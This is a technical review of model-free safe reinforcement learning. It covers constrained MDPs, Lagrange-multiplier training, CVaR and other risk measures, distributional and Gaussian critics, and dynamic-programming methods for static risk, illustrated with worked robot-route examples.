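# Risk Awareness and Human Expertise in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning

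## Safe reinforcement learning without a model, and why risk and expertise are added

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls a robot, a vehicle or a game character, learns to act by trial and error. It receives a numerical score for the results of its actions and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep harm within bounds. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field to cover harm both during learning and afterwards. Harm during learning calls for rather different remedies from harm afterwards.

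### How an agent learns without a model

Take a small wheeled robot in a room. It has to reach a marked spot, and the floor has several patches that it should stay off. At each step its sensors supply the state *s*: the direction and distance of the spot and the patches, and the robot's own speed. The action *a* is a pair of numbers, one for turning and one for driving. The reward *r* is a small number for progress towards the spot and a larger one on arrival. The policy π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of each action in each state, and in current systems it is a neural network. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards,

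$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them, so the agent also learns a critic, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the future reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. Suppose the critic's estimate for driving forward from the doorway is 5. The robot drives forward and receives a reward of 1, and the critic's estimate for the next state and action is 6. With γ = 0.9, the new target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so training moves the estimate part of the way from 5 to 6.4. The difference of 1.4 is the temporal-difference error. Actor-critic learning trains the policy (the actor) alongside the critic. The critic learns from experience, and the actor shifts probability towards actions with high *Q* values.

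In that update, the critic used the state the robot actually reached. The method is therefore model-free, meaning that the agent learns its policy or critic directly from experience, without a model that predicts the environment's next state. A model-based agent learns such a predictor and uses it to plan or to generate practice experience. *SafeDreamer* (2023), for instance, combines safe reinforcement learning with a learned "world model".

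A good model lets an agent simulate a dangerous manoeuvre without performing it, but the agent must first gather the data to build that model. García and Fernández point out that exploring aggressively to learn an accurate model can itself end in catastrophe. They also found that few model-based methods at the time could handle large or continuous state and action spaces, and most of the work in their survey was model-free.

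Many model-free agents also store each transition (the state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer and reuse old transitions in later updates, so the critic can learn from one collision many times. Other popular algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), learn from each fresh batch of experience and then discard it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as a fundamental limit on how safely such an agent can train, because it must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

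### A budget for cost

Ray and colleagues give two reasons why subtracting a fixed penalty from the robot's reward whenever it touches a patch is a poor way to keep it off the patches. First, nobody can calculate beforehand which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot cuts across the patches because the time saved outweighs it, and if the penalty is too large, the robot may learn nothing at all. Second, a penalty that produces good behaviour by the end of training does not guarantee good behaviour during training.

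They propose the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as the standard alternative. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the set-up above, with states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost *c*, a number separate from reward that records harm or rule-breaking at a step, and a budget *d*:

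$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

For the robot, *c* is 1 at each step on a patch and 0 otherwise. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, *c* is summed without discounting, and *d* is 25. The robot may thus spend an average of up to 25 steps per episode, or 2.5% of its time, doing something unsafe.

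Ray and colleagues address the fair objection that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that an error in it can produce an unsafe agent just as an error in the reward can. They answer that agents can learn costs from data people supply, as they already do with rewards. They also expect costs to transfer between tasks better than rewards. "Do not strike a person" applies whatever a robot is assembling, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. They present this claim about transfer as a conjecture and do not test it in their experiments.

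A constraint can also limit the expected cost at every step, E[*c*ₜ | *s*ₜ] ≤ ε, instead of setting a budget for the whole episode. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compare the two in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*. If ε = (1 − γ)*d*, the per-step limit implies the episode budget, but not the reverse, since discounted costs of at most (1 − γ)*d* at every step sum to at most *d*. They consider the episode budget suitable for quantities such as energy consumption, and the per-step limit indispensable for avoiding accidents. Enforcing the per-step limit one step at a time is awkward, though, because a robot that is moving fast may already be unable to stop. They therefore use a cost critic, which estimates the discounted future cost of an action, and require its estimate to stay small in every state the agent visits.

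### The multiplier as a price

The most common way to train under an episode budget is to turn the budget into an adjustable penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied Ray and colleagues' paper, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer sets the fine, but in constrained reinforcement learning the designer sets an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

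The fine is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

When the policy overspends, the bracket is positive and the minimisation pushes λ up. When the policy underspends, λ falls, though never below zero. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the update as

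$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

with a step size *K*. One round of training then goes as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm averages the cost per episode and subtracts the budget.
3. It adds *K* times the difference to λ, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative.
4. It updates two critics, one for reward and one for cost.
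5. It changes the policy so as to raise reward minus λ times cost.

Stooke and colleagues keep the two critics separate because λ can change quickly. They also divide the objective in the last step by 1 + λ so that a large λ does not cause drastic changes to the policy.

For example, suppose the budget is 25, *K* is 0.01 and λ starts at 0.50. The first batch has an average cost of 60, which is 35 over budget, so λ rises to 0.85. The policy becomes more careful and the next batch averages 40. That is still 15 over, so λ rises to 1.00. The third batch averages 20, which is 5 under, so λ falls to 0.95.

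In the second round, λ rose even though the cost was already falling, because the update accumulates past excesses. Control engineers call this integral control. Stooke and colleagues trace a familiar problem to it, in which the cost overshoots the budget and then oscillates around it, with λ a quarter of a cycle out of step. In one task for a four-legged robot, the oscillations lasted throughout training. They add one term proportional to the current excess and another that responds to any rise in cost since the last round. In their experiments, the proportional term damped the oscillations, and the other term could prevent the overshoot.

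Even the plain multiplier removes most of the excess over the budget by the end of training, but it considerably reduces performance. Ray and colleagues averaged results over 18 simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. PPO with a multiplier cut the excess to 2.6% of what ordinary PPO produced and kept 24% of its reward. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, the average reward fell to zero. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which calculates the penalty from scratch at every update, kept 78% of the reward but also 59% of the excess. Ray and colleagues tuned all of these algorithms by hand and warn against treating the scores as the best each can achieve.

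### Rare disasters and unknown dangers

Suppose the multiplier works perfectly and the average cost settles at 25. Under one policy with this average, the robot touches the patches for 25 steps in every episode. Under another, it avoids them completely in 39 episodes out of 40 but stays on a patch for all 1,000 steps of the remaining one. The update for λ uses only the average, so it is the same for both policies. The difference between them hardly matters if the patches are wet paint, but it matters a great deal if each step on a patch stands for damage to a person or a machine.

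Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) note in *Sauté RL* that an autonomous vehicle can still cause a catastrophe if it stays in its lane only on average, and that a plane that lands safely with probability 0.99 may not be safe enough.

One response is to replace the mean with a measure of the bad tail, such as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst share α of outcomes. Sootla and colleagues aim for a stricter constraint that holds with probability one. They add the unspent part of the budget to the state, so that the policy can grow more cautious as the budget runs down. An ordinary CMDP policy does not track the remaining budget, so a robot that has used up its 25 steps acts exactly like one in the same position that has used none. Sootla and colleagues also replace the normal task score with a large penalty once the budget is gone. The guarantee holds only for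 an idealised version with an infinite penalty, which any finite penalty only approximates.

Neither change helps an agent that has no information about where the danger is. At the start of training, the cost critic's estimates are arbitrary and only observed costs can correct them, so the robot has to drive onto a patch to learn that it is costly. García and Fernández conclude more generally that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid every undesirable state without some outside knowledge, because random exploration has to visit such a state before it can be labeled undesirable. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) presents the same conflict as a dilemma, in which a focus on safety restricts the exploration through which the agent learns to be safe.

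This argument rules out a guarantee of zero training violations (unsafe events while the agent is learning), but the number could still be small, and a replay buffer or a better critic may well reduce it. How much these violations matter depends on where the agent trains. In a faithful simulator, a thousand crashes use up only computing time, and the designer needs to worry only about the final policy. Ray and colleagues expect simulators to be inadequate for very complex systems and for systems that deal with people, and they expect training to then move into the real world. Anyone who doubts that prediction has less reason to care about safe exploration, but still has as much reason to care about rare disasters.

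The two problems often appear together in the literature. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, includes the propositions that an agent should account for the distribution of its cumulative cost and that no one can ensure safety during training without prior knowledge.

### The 2015 division of the field

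García and Fernández sorted the methods of their time into two branches, which match the two problems fairly well.

Methods in the first branch change the optimisation criterion, the quantity the agent maximises. The most drastic change is to maximise the worst-case return. In an example that the survey takes from Heger, one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ, while another has 310 + 2γ for both. A risk-neutral agent, which considers only the mean, picks the first policy because its expected return is one unit higher. A worst-case agent picks the second because its worst case is 266 units better. Used everywhere, the worst-case criterion is too pessimistic, because it gives full weight to disasters that may never happen. Risk-sensitive criteria are milder. They subtract a weighted measure of risk from the expected return, such as its variance or the probability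 of reaching an error state. This branch also includes the constrained criterion, to which the CMDP belongs, and a few measures from finance.

Methods in the second branch change how the agent explores but not the criterion. Most use external knowledge. A teacher can supply examples that initialise the learner, demonstrations from which the learner derives a whole policy, or advice during learning. The learner may ask for advice or the teacher may decide when to give it, and in some systems the teacher takes over the controls. In the survey, the teacher can be a person or a simple controller, and need not be an expert. García and Fernández warn that initial knowledge guides the agent through familiar states at first, but later exploration still leads to states that the examples did not cover.

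The rest of the second branch uses a risk metric in place of a teacher. Gehring and Precup, for instance, track the typical size of the temporal-difference error for each action in each state, and give a bonus to actions with small errors, whose results they consider more controllable. The agent has to learn this metric too, so it offers little protection in the first steps of training, when the agent knows least.

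García and Fernández acknowledge that the branches overlap. Changing the criterion also changes exploration, because it changes which actions look attractive, and they note that the constrained criterion could fit in either branch. The division still reflects a real difference in purpose. Most of the worst-case and risk-sensitive methods they reviewed were designed to produce a safe final policy, with little attention to what happened during learning.

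Later methods more often cross the 2015 survey's line between changing the criterion and changing exploration. Zhang and colleagues instead sort model-free methods by mechanism. Some methods correct an unsafe action by moving it to the nearest one that a learned model of the cost rates as safe. Others hand control to a separate recovery policy when a critic predicts danger. A third group builds the constraint into the training objective, and Zhang and colleagues' own method combines such an objective with correction of the resulting actions. The recovery approach is hard to place in the 2015 scheme because a learned estimate of risk decides when a second policy steps in, much as a teacher might. Correction is also hard to place because it continues after exploration ends. The survey treats expertise as a way to guide exploration, but when people supply the data from which an agent learns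 its costs, as Ray and colleagues suggested, their knowledge becomes part of the criterion.

### Test environments

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from a few simulators. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can be asked to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. It may have to avoid hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving obstacles called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has two levels of difficulty with constraints, giving the 18 tasks mentioned above, and nine further versions have no constraints. The simulator randomises the layout for each episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

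*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended this suite after the software link between Safety Gym and its physics engine lost support in 2021. It added robots, speed limits, tasks that rely only on camera images, multi-agent tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. Scores on tasks with the same name are not always comparable. For example, the *SafeDreamer* experiments used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a modified state representation and an additional rear view.

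MetaDrive is a lightweight driving simulator that assembles road maps from blocks such as straights, junctions and roundabouts, and fills them with traffic. Because it can generate a practically unlimited number of maps, researchers can train an agent on one set of roads and test it on another. The agent typically incurs costs for collisions and leaving the road.

CARLA is an open-source urban driving simulator that looks more realistic. It models towns with other vehicles, pedestrians and changing weather, and gives the agent simulated camera and lidar data, so it is the more demanding of the two to run.

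## Risk measures and how an agent estimates them

A risk measure condenses the possible outcomes of a policy into a single number. For a safe agent, the outcome is usually the total cost *C* of an episode, which varies between episodes even under a fixed policy. The mean is one such measure, but it can hide rare, large costs. For example, suppose a robot can cross a room by two routes with a cost budget of 5. Route A costs 0 with probability 0.95 and 40 with probability 0.05, while route B always costs 3. The mean cost is 2 on route A and 3 on route B, so both routes meet a constraint on the mean and A looks better, even though one in twenty crossings on A costs eight times the budget.

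### Five measures of risk

Variance is the mean squared distance from the mean. It is 76 on route A (a standard deviation of about 8.7) and 0 on route B, so A is riskier by this measure. However, unusually low costs raise variance as much as unusually high ones, and variance does not show how high costs are overall. A third route that always costs 40 would also have a variance of 0. Designers therefore tend to add a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean.

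Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest cost that the robot exceeds in at most a share α of episodes:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{x : P(C \le x) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

With α = 0.1, this is the 90th percentile. On route A it is 0 because 95% of crossings cost nothing, and it would still be 0 even if the rare disaster cost 40 million.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst share α of outcomes, is also the average of all the VaRs from level 0 to level α:

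$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du.$$

The worst 10% of crossings on route A consist of the 5% that cost 40 and another 5% that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 20. On route B it is 3. Only route B meets a CVaR budget of 5. The CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards 0.

Many papers instead define CVaR as the mean of all costs at or above the VaR. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. It also uses a confidence level β = 1 − α, so its β = 0.9 means the worst 10%. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) points out that the two definitions agree if costs vary continuously. They disagree on route A, where the VaR is 0 and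 every crossing costs at least 0, so the second definition gives the plain mean of 2. Anyone who codes this simpler formula can run into the same problem when costs count collisions, because those costs are whole numbers.

Entropic risk has no cut-off between the tail and the rest. It weights every outcome exponentially,

$$\frac{1}{k}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{kC}\big],$$

where a larger *k* means more caution. Route A scores 2.4 with *k* = 0.01 and 13 with *k* = 0.1.

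Spectral risk generalises CVaR to a weighted average of the VaRs at all levels, in which worse outcomes never receive less weight than better ones. CVaR gives equal weight to all outcomes in the worst share α and none to the rest. A designer who also cares about ordinary episodes could put half the weight on the mean and half on the CVaR of the worst 10%, which gives 11 for route A. Somebody has to choose α, *k* or the weights, though some methods infer an expert's attitude to risk from their behaviour.

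### What coherence requires

Mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions:

- Monotonicity: if one policy never costs more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of 5 raises the risk by 5.
- Positive homogeneity: if every cost doubles, the risk doubles.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two costs together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.

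The conditions come from finance. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue that robotics also needs such axioms, because roboticists had paid little attention to what makes a risk metric good.

The mean plus five standard deviations, for example, breaks monotonicity. It is about 46 on route A and 40 on the route that always costs 40, so an agent using this measure would choose a certain disaster over a 5% chance of one.

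VaR is not subadditive. Suppose the robot crosses three times by route A, with independent outcomes. Each crossing has a VaR of 0 at α = 0.1, but the chance of at least one disaster is 14%, so the VaR of the total is 40. A safety team that approved each crossing separately would approve a plan that fails the same test. The CVaR of the total is about 43, which is less than the sum of the three separate CVaRs, 60.

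Entropic risk is not positively homogeneous. If route A's disaster costs 80 instead of 40, the entropic risk at *k* = 0.1 rises from 13 to 50. Changing units therefore changes how cautious the agent is unless the designer also rescales *k*, though this is more inconvenient than dangerous.

CVaR and spectral risk meet all four conditions for coherence, but so does the plain mean. Requiring coherence therefore rules out some bad measures but does not ensure that an agent is risk-averse.

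### CVaR from recorded episodes

An agent does not know the probabilities and has to estimate the CVaR from experience. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 makes this convenient:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t \Big\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-t,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The threshold *t* is a trial value, and max(*C* − *t*, 0) is the amount by which *C* exceeds *t* in an episode. On route A with α = 0.1, *t* = 0 gives 0 + 2/0.1 = 20, *t* = 10 gives 10 + 1.5/0.1 = 25, and *t* = 40 gives 40. The minimum is 20, and the threshold that gives it is the VaR. In practice, the agent replaces the expectation with an average over recorded episodes and adjusts *t* by gradient descent, which works well because the expression is convex in *t*.

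The estimate depends on very little data, because only two episodes in a batch of 20 belong to the worst 10%. Route A has a 36% chance of producing no disaster in 20 crossings, and in that case the estimated CVaR is 0.

Enwerem and colleagues smooth the recorded costs with kernel density estimation, which replaces each sample with a small bell curve. In a test on a heavy-tailed distribution, the error in the CVaR fell as the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, though they caution that more samples may not improve the estimated distribution much. They kept the width of the bell curves fixed, which leaves some error that more data can't remove.

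### Critics that learn a distribution

Whole-episode samples also arrive slowly, and they do not reveal which action caused the cost. A distributional critic addresses both problems. It estimates the distribution *Z*(*s*, *a*) of future cost after each action, and it learns from single steps, as an ordinary critic does. Its update rests on the distributional Bellman equation, which *QUOTA* (2018) gives for rewards and which reads, for costs,

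$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} c + \gamma Z(s',a').$$

The *D* means that the two sides have the same distribution. To form a target, the agent takes the predicted distribution at the next state and action, shrinks it by γ and shifts it by the cost it just observed.

The critic needs a finite description of a distribution. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) introduced the most common one, a list of *N* quantiles. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) describes the same representation, in which the probability range is divided into *N* equal intervals and each quantile is taken at the midpoint of its interval. With *N* = 20, the levels are 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975.

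Quantile regression trains each entry with a lopsided loss. If *u* is the target minus the estimate, the loss for the quantile at level τ is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big|\;L(u),$$

where **1**{*u* < 0} is 1 if the estimate is too high and 0 otherwise, and *L* is, in the simplest case, the absolute error. A target above the estimate pushes it up with force τ, and a target below pushes it down with force 1 − τ. The pushes balance when a share τ of the targets lies below.

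The top quantile on route A, at level 0.975, has a current estimate of 10. The target is 40 in 5% of updates and pushes the estimate up with force 0.975, which averages 0.049 over all updates. In the other 95%, the target is 0 and pushes the estimate down with force 0.025, which averages 0.024. The upward push is larger on average, so the estimate rises towards 40. For the next quantile down, at level 0.925, the average pushes are 0.046 up and 0.071 down, so its estimate falls towards 0. These two quantiles represent the worst 10% of outcomes, and once their estimates reach 40 and 0, their mean is the correct 20.

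Most implementations use the Huber loss for *L*, which is quadratic for errors smaller than a constant κ and linear for larger ones. This makes training steadier when data are noisy but introduces a small bias. With κ = 1, for example, the top quantile on route A settles about half a unit below 40.

A more serious error comes from using too few quantiles. With *N* = 5, the highest level is 0.9, where the true value is 0. The critic then converges to 0 for every quantile, so its estimates of both the mean and the CVaR miss the disaster. Implicit quantile networks take the level τ as an input instead of using a fixed list, so one network can return any quantile. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) estimates cost in this way and gives a theoretical bound on the error in the resulting CVaR.

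An agent can compute other measures from the same list. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) averages the quantiles to get the mean cost and averages their squares to get the mean square. For route A, the twenty ideal values give a mean of 2 and a mean square of 80, which yield the correct variance of 80 − 2² = 76.

### The Gaussian shortcut

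Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, use a simpler critic with two outputs, the mean *Q* and the variance ϒ of the future return, and treat the distribution as Gaussian. The mean follows the ordinary Bellman equation. Their equation for the variance has five terms, but if the immediate cost *c* is fixed by the state and action it reduces to

$$\Upsilon(s,a) = \gamma^2\big(\mathbb{E}[\Upsilon(s',a')] + \mathrm{Var}[Q(s',a')]\big).$$

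The uncertainty before a step is thus the average uncertainty that remains after it plus the spread in expected outcomes across the states the agent might reach, with both terms discounted. Training reduces the Wasserstein distance between the predicted Gaussian and its target. Here, that distance depends only on the differences in their means and standard deviations.

The CVaR of a Gaussian cost has a closed form,

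$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{\Upsilon},$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The factor in front of the standard deviation is 1.75 for the worst 10% and 2.06 for the worst 5%. Tang and colleagues print it as φ(α)/Φ(α), which appears to be a slip. That expression never exceeds 0.8, so an agent that used it literally would stay much less cautious than its α suggests.

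The following values for route A assume that both critics have learned perfectly and ignore the small Huber bias.

| Worst share α | True CVaR | Gaussian formula | 20 quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 10% | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| 5% | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 1% | 40 | 25 | 40 |

The Gaussian formula overstates the risk at 50% and understates it by half at 5%. Choosing a more cautious risk level barely helps, because a 5% chance of disaster can have the same mean and variance as moderate everyday variation. The formula is more reasonable when the total cost is a sum of many small and nearly independent costs, since such sums are close to Gaussian. It also saves computation. The agent needs a CVaR for every state and action in every update, which Tang and colleagues thought would take too much computation to estimate by sampling.

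### Chance and ignorance

Even a perfectly accurate value of 20 for route A describes only aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data will not reduce. The robot may know the odds exactly and still not know whether the next crossing will go wrong. Epistemic uncertainty is the agent's lack of knowledge, which more experience can remove.

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a mapping of 72 papers, makes the same distinction with the example of an agent that might fall into a hole. If the environment is deterministic, the fall involves no chance. The hole is a danger only while the agent is exploring, and with enough experience the agent can avoid it every time.

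Quantile critics, Gaussian critics and a CVaR computed from recorded episodes all estimate the randomness of the environment, but none of them measures the agent's uncertainty from lack of data. For an action that the robot has never tried, a quantile critic still outputs twenty numbers, which come from its initial weights and from whatever it learned about other actions. If those numbers happen to be low and close together, the untried action looks safe. A small α does not help, because the worst 10% of this distribution is as meaningless as the rest.

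Researchers commonly estimate ignorance by training an ensemble, a set of critics that start from different random weights. The critics agree where data are plentiful and tend to disagree where data are scarce. Their disagreement is an imperfect measure of ignorance, since they can all make the same mistake far from the data. Keswani and colleagues combine a diverse ensemble for reward with an implicit quantile network for cost in one agent.

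Enwerem and colleagues suggest that their smoothed cost distribution captures both kinds of uncertainty because it also reflects the limited number of samples. That is doubtful if the smoothing width is fixed, as in their test, because the smoothing then adds the same spread after ten samples as after ten thousand. The added spread therefore doesn't show how much the agent has yet to learn.

### Whole episodes and single steps

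An ordinary critic can learn step by step because the mean cost of an episode is the average, over possible next states, of the mean cost from each state. CVaR cannot be averaged over next states in this way.

No formula can compute the CVaR of an episode from the CVaRs of the next states at the same α. Suppose a coin flip sends the robot to one of two rooms, and the CVaR of the worst 10% is 20 in each room. If both rooms cost 20 for certain, the CVaR of the whole episode is 20. If one room costs 20 for certain and the other contains only route A, the worst 10% of episodes includes the 2.5% that cost 40 and another 7.5% that cost 20. The CVaR of the whole episode is then 25, although the CVaR of each room is still 20.

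The best action can also depend on what has already happened. Suppose that in one episode out of ten, a blocked corridor forces the robot into a detour that costs 10 and ends at a junction between routes A and B. The other nine episodes cost nothing. The worst 10% are then the episodes with a detour, and the CVaR is 10 plus the mean cost from the junction: 12 if the robot takes A and 13 if it takes B. A robot that plans at the start therefore chooses A. But at the junction, the CVaR of the remaining cost is 20 for A and 3 for B, so a robot that recalculates there prefers B.

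The literature calls this reversal time inconsistency. The calculation at the start favours a gamble because the episode is already among the worst, and within that group the measure depends only on the mean. If the robot started every episode at the junction, without a detour, the same measure would favour B. The best policy therefore depends on more than the robot's current position.

One remedy is to replace the static risk measure in the example with a nested, or dynamic, one. A static measure applies once to the total cost of the episode, while a nested measure applies at every step to the immediate cost plus the risk of what follows. A nested measure has its own Bellman equation and is time-consistent, so the robot would plan to choose B and still choose it at the junction.

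*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that nesting has the drawback of compounding the risk of a bad outcome at every step. On ten independent crossings by route A, the mean total is 20 and the static CVaR of the worst 10% is about 80. The nested CVaR is 200, because each crossing contributes its full 20, as though moderately bad luck struck every time. With a budget of 100, a designer would reject these crossings under the nested measure but accept them under the static one.

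*On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) uses the static measure and notes that it is often easier to interpret. A regulator can check "the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes" against records, whereas a nested value of 200 corresponds to no such group of episodes. The junction example is still a fair objection to the static measure, because few people would want a robot to take more risks because an episode has already gone badly.

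### Adding a threshold to the state

Those who keep the static measure can restore a step-by-step method by giving the policy one more piece of information. Bäuerle and Ott showed this in 2011, starting from the sampling formula. Once *t* is fixed, the only thing left to minimise is an ordinary expectation, the mean amount by which the episode overshoots *t*. To predict the overshoot, the agent needs only its position and the part of the threshold it has not yet used. Call that part *b*. It starts at *t*, and after a step with cost *c* it becomes

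$$b' = \frac{b-c}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by γ keeps *b* in the same units as the remaining discounted costs. Without discounting, the update is a plain subtraction, which *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies to rewards. The agent solves an ordinary problem on the enlarged state (*s*, *b*), then searches for the starting value *t* that gives the lowest CVaR.

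At the junction, the extra variable distinguishes the two situations. With a starting threshold of 10, the detour leaves *b* = 0. The expected overshoot is then 2 on route A and 3 on route B, so the robot takes A. If every episode starts at the junction, the best threshold is 3. The expected overshoot is then 0.05 × 37 = 1.85 on A and 0 on B, so the robot takes B. *Sauté RL* also adds a remaining amount to the state, but the designer sets its starting value, while here the algorithm finds it.

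*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) calls the variable a stock and traces how later work extended it to expected utility and spectral risk. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) builds on that extension, using a distributional critic to find policies for spectral risk measures.

### Two shortcuts that failed

The remaining threshold is a continuous number with no natural bounds, and many researchers thought it impractical to track. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed that the agent track the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. They started from a correct result by Pflug and Pichler, who showed that the CVaR of a fixed policy is a weighted average of the CVaRs at the next states. Each next state has its own adjusted risk level, and the weights are the least favourable ones allowed. In the coin-flip example, route A's room has weight 0.25 and a CVaR of 40 at its adjusted level of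 5%, and the other room has weight 0.75 and cost 20. The weighted average is 10 + 15 = 25, which is the correct CVaR.

The error arises when the method also chooses the actions. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, demonstrated it with a counterexample that uses rewards, so higher is better, and sets α to 0.5. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the second state it receives 10. In the first it can take 0 for certain, or take a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6. The safe action gives a CVaR of 0 and the gamble gives −14, so the best achievable value is 0, but the method of Chow and colleagues returns 4.

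The 4 arises because the calculation fixes the unfavourable weights first and then picks the best action for those weights. It uses the safe action when the first state has a low weight and the gamble when it has a high one. A real policy must fix its action first, and the unfavourable weights then depend on that choice. A finer grid of risk levels does not remove the gap. Hau and colleagues list several published methods that inherit the error and note that it also affects work on motion planning for automated vehicles. The analogous method for VaR and the approach that tracks accumulated reward are both sound.

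Godbout and Durand explain the failure by comparing a policy's calculated value with its true CVaR. They prove that any error makes the policy look safer than it is, which is the worse kind of error for a safety method. They also construct a problem in which no single policy that tracks the risk level is optimal for every starting level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each.

The other shortcut is for an agent with a distributional critic to pick, in each state, the action whose predicted distribution has the best CVaR. At the junction this rule always selects route B because it ignores the detour, so the CVaR for the whole episode is 13 instead of 12. Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that such rules optimise neither the static measure nor the nested one. They proposed a threshold that moves during the episode and a new distributional operator. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement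 Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that they did not prove that repeated use of the operator converges, and that the agent must estimate the moving threshold from the distribution it is still learning.

### Muni and colleagues' operator

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) returns to the remaining threshold and fixes two practical defects in Bäuerle and Ott's version. In that version, the agent receives no signal until the end of the episode, when it learns the total overshoot. Their Bellman operator, the rule that turns one estimate of the values into the next, also leads to the right answer only if the starting estimate belongs to a narrow class of unbounded functions. Learning algorithms normally work with bounded functions, and for these, repeated updates lead to a useless estimate of zero everywhere.

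Their change is to charge for overshoot as it occurs. They work with rewards, and in terms of cost the new signal at each step is

$$\tilde r = \max(-b,\,0) - \max(c-b,\,0),$$

which is minus the overshoot that this step adds. Suppose the threshold is 5, the costs are 3, 4 and 2, and there is no discounting. The remaining threshold goes from 5 to 2, −2 and −4. The old version gives signals of 0, 0 and −4, and the new one gives 0, −2 and −2. The totals are equal because each step's second term cancels the next step's first term, so the best policy is unchanged.

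The new operator is

$$\bar T\bar v(s,b) = \max_a \Big\{\tilde r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\bar v\Big(s',\,\tfrac{b-c}{\gamma}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

It is a contraction: each application shrinks the distance between any two bounded estimates to at most γ times its previous value. Repeated updates therefore converge to the correct values from any bounded start. Muni and colleagues also prove that *b* can stay within fixed limits without loss, which resolves the earlier objection that the variable is unbounded.

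The algorithm still has to round *b* to a grid, and its guaranteed accuracy gets worse as caution increases, meaning as α gets smaller. With grid spacing Δ, the error in the CVaR is at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α). Suppose no step costs more than 1, γ is 0.9 and Δ is 0.01. The bound is then 0.9 for the worst 10% of outcomes and 9 for the worst 1%. The second bound guarantees almost nothing, because the total discounted cost is at most 10. Actual errors may be much smaller, and a finer grid reduces the bound in proportion.

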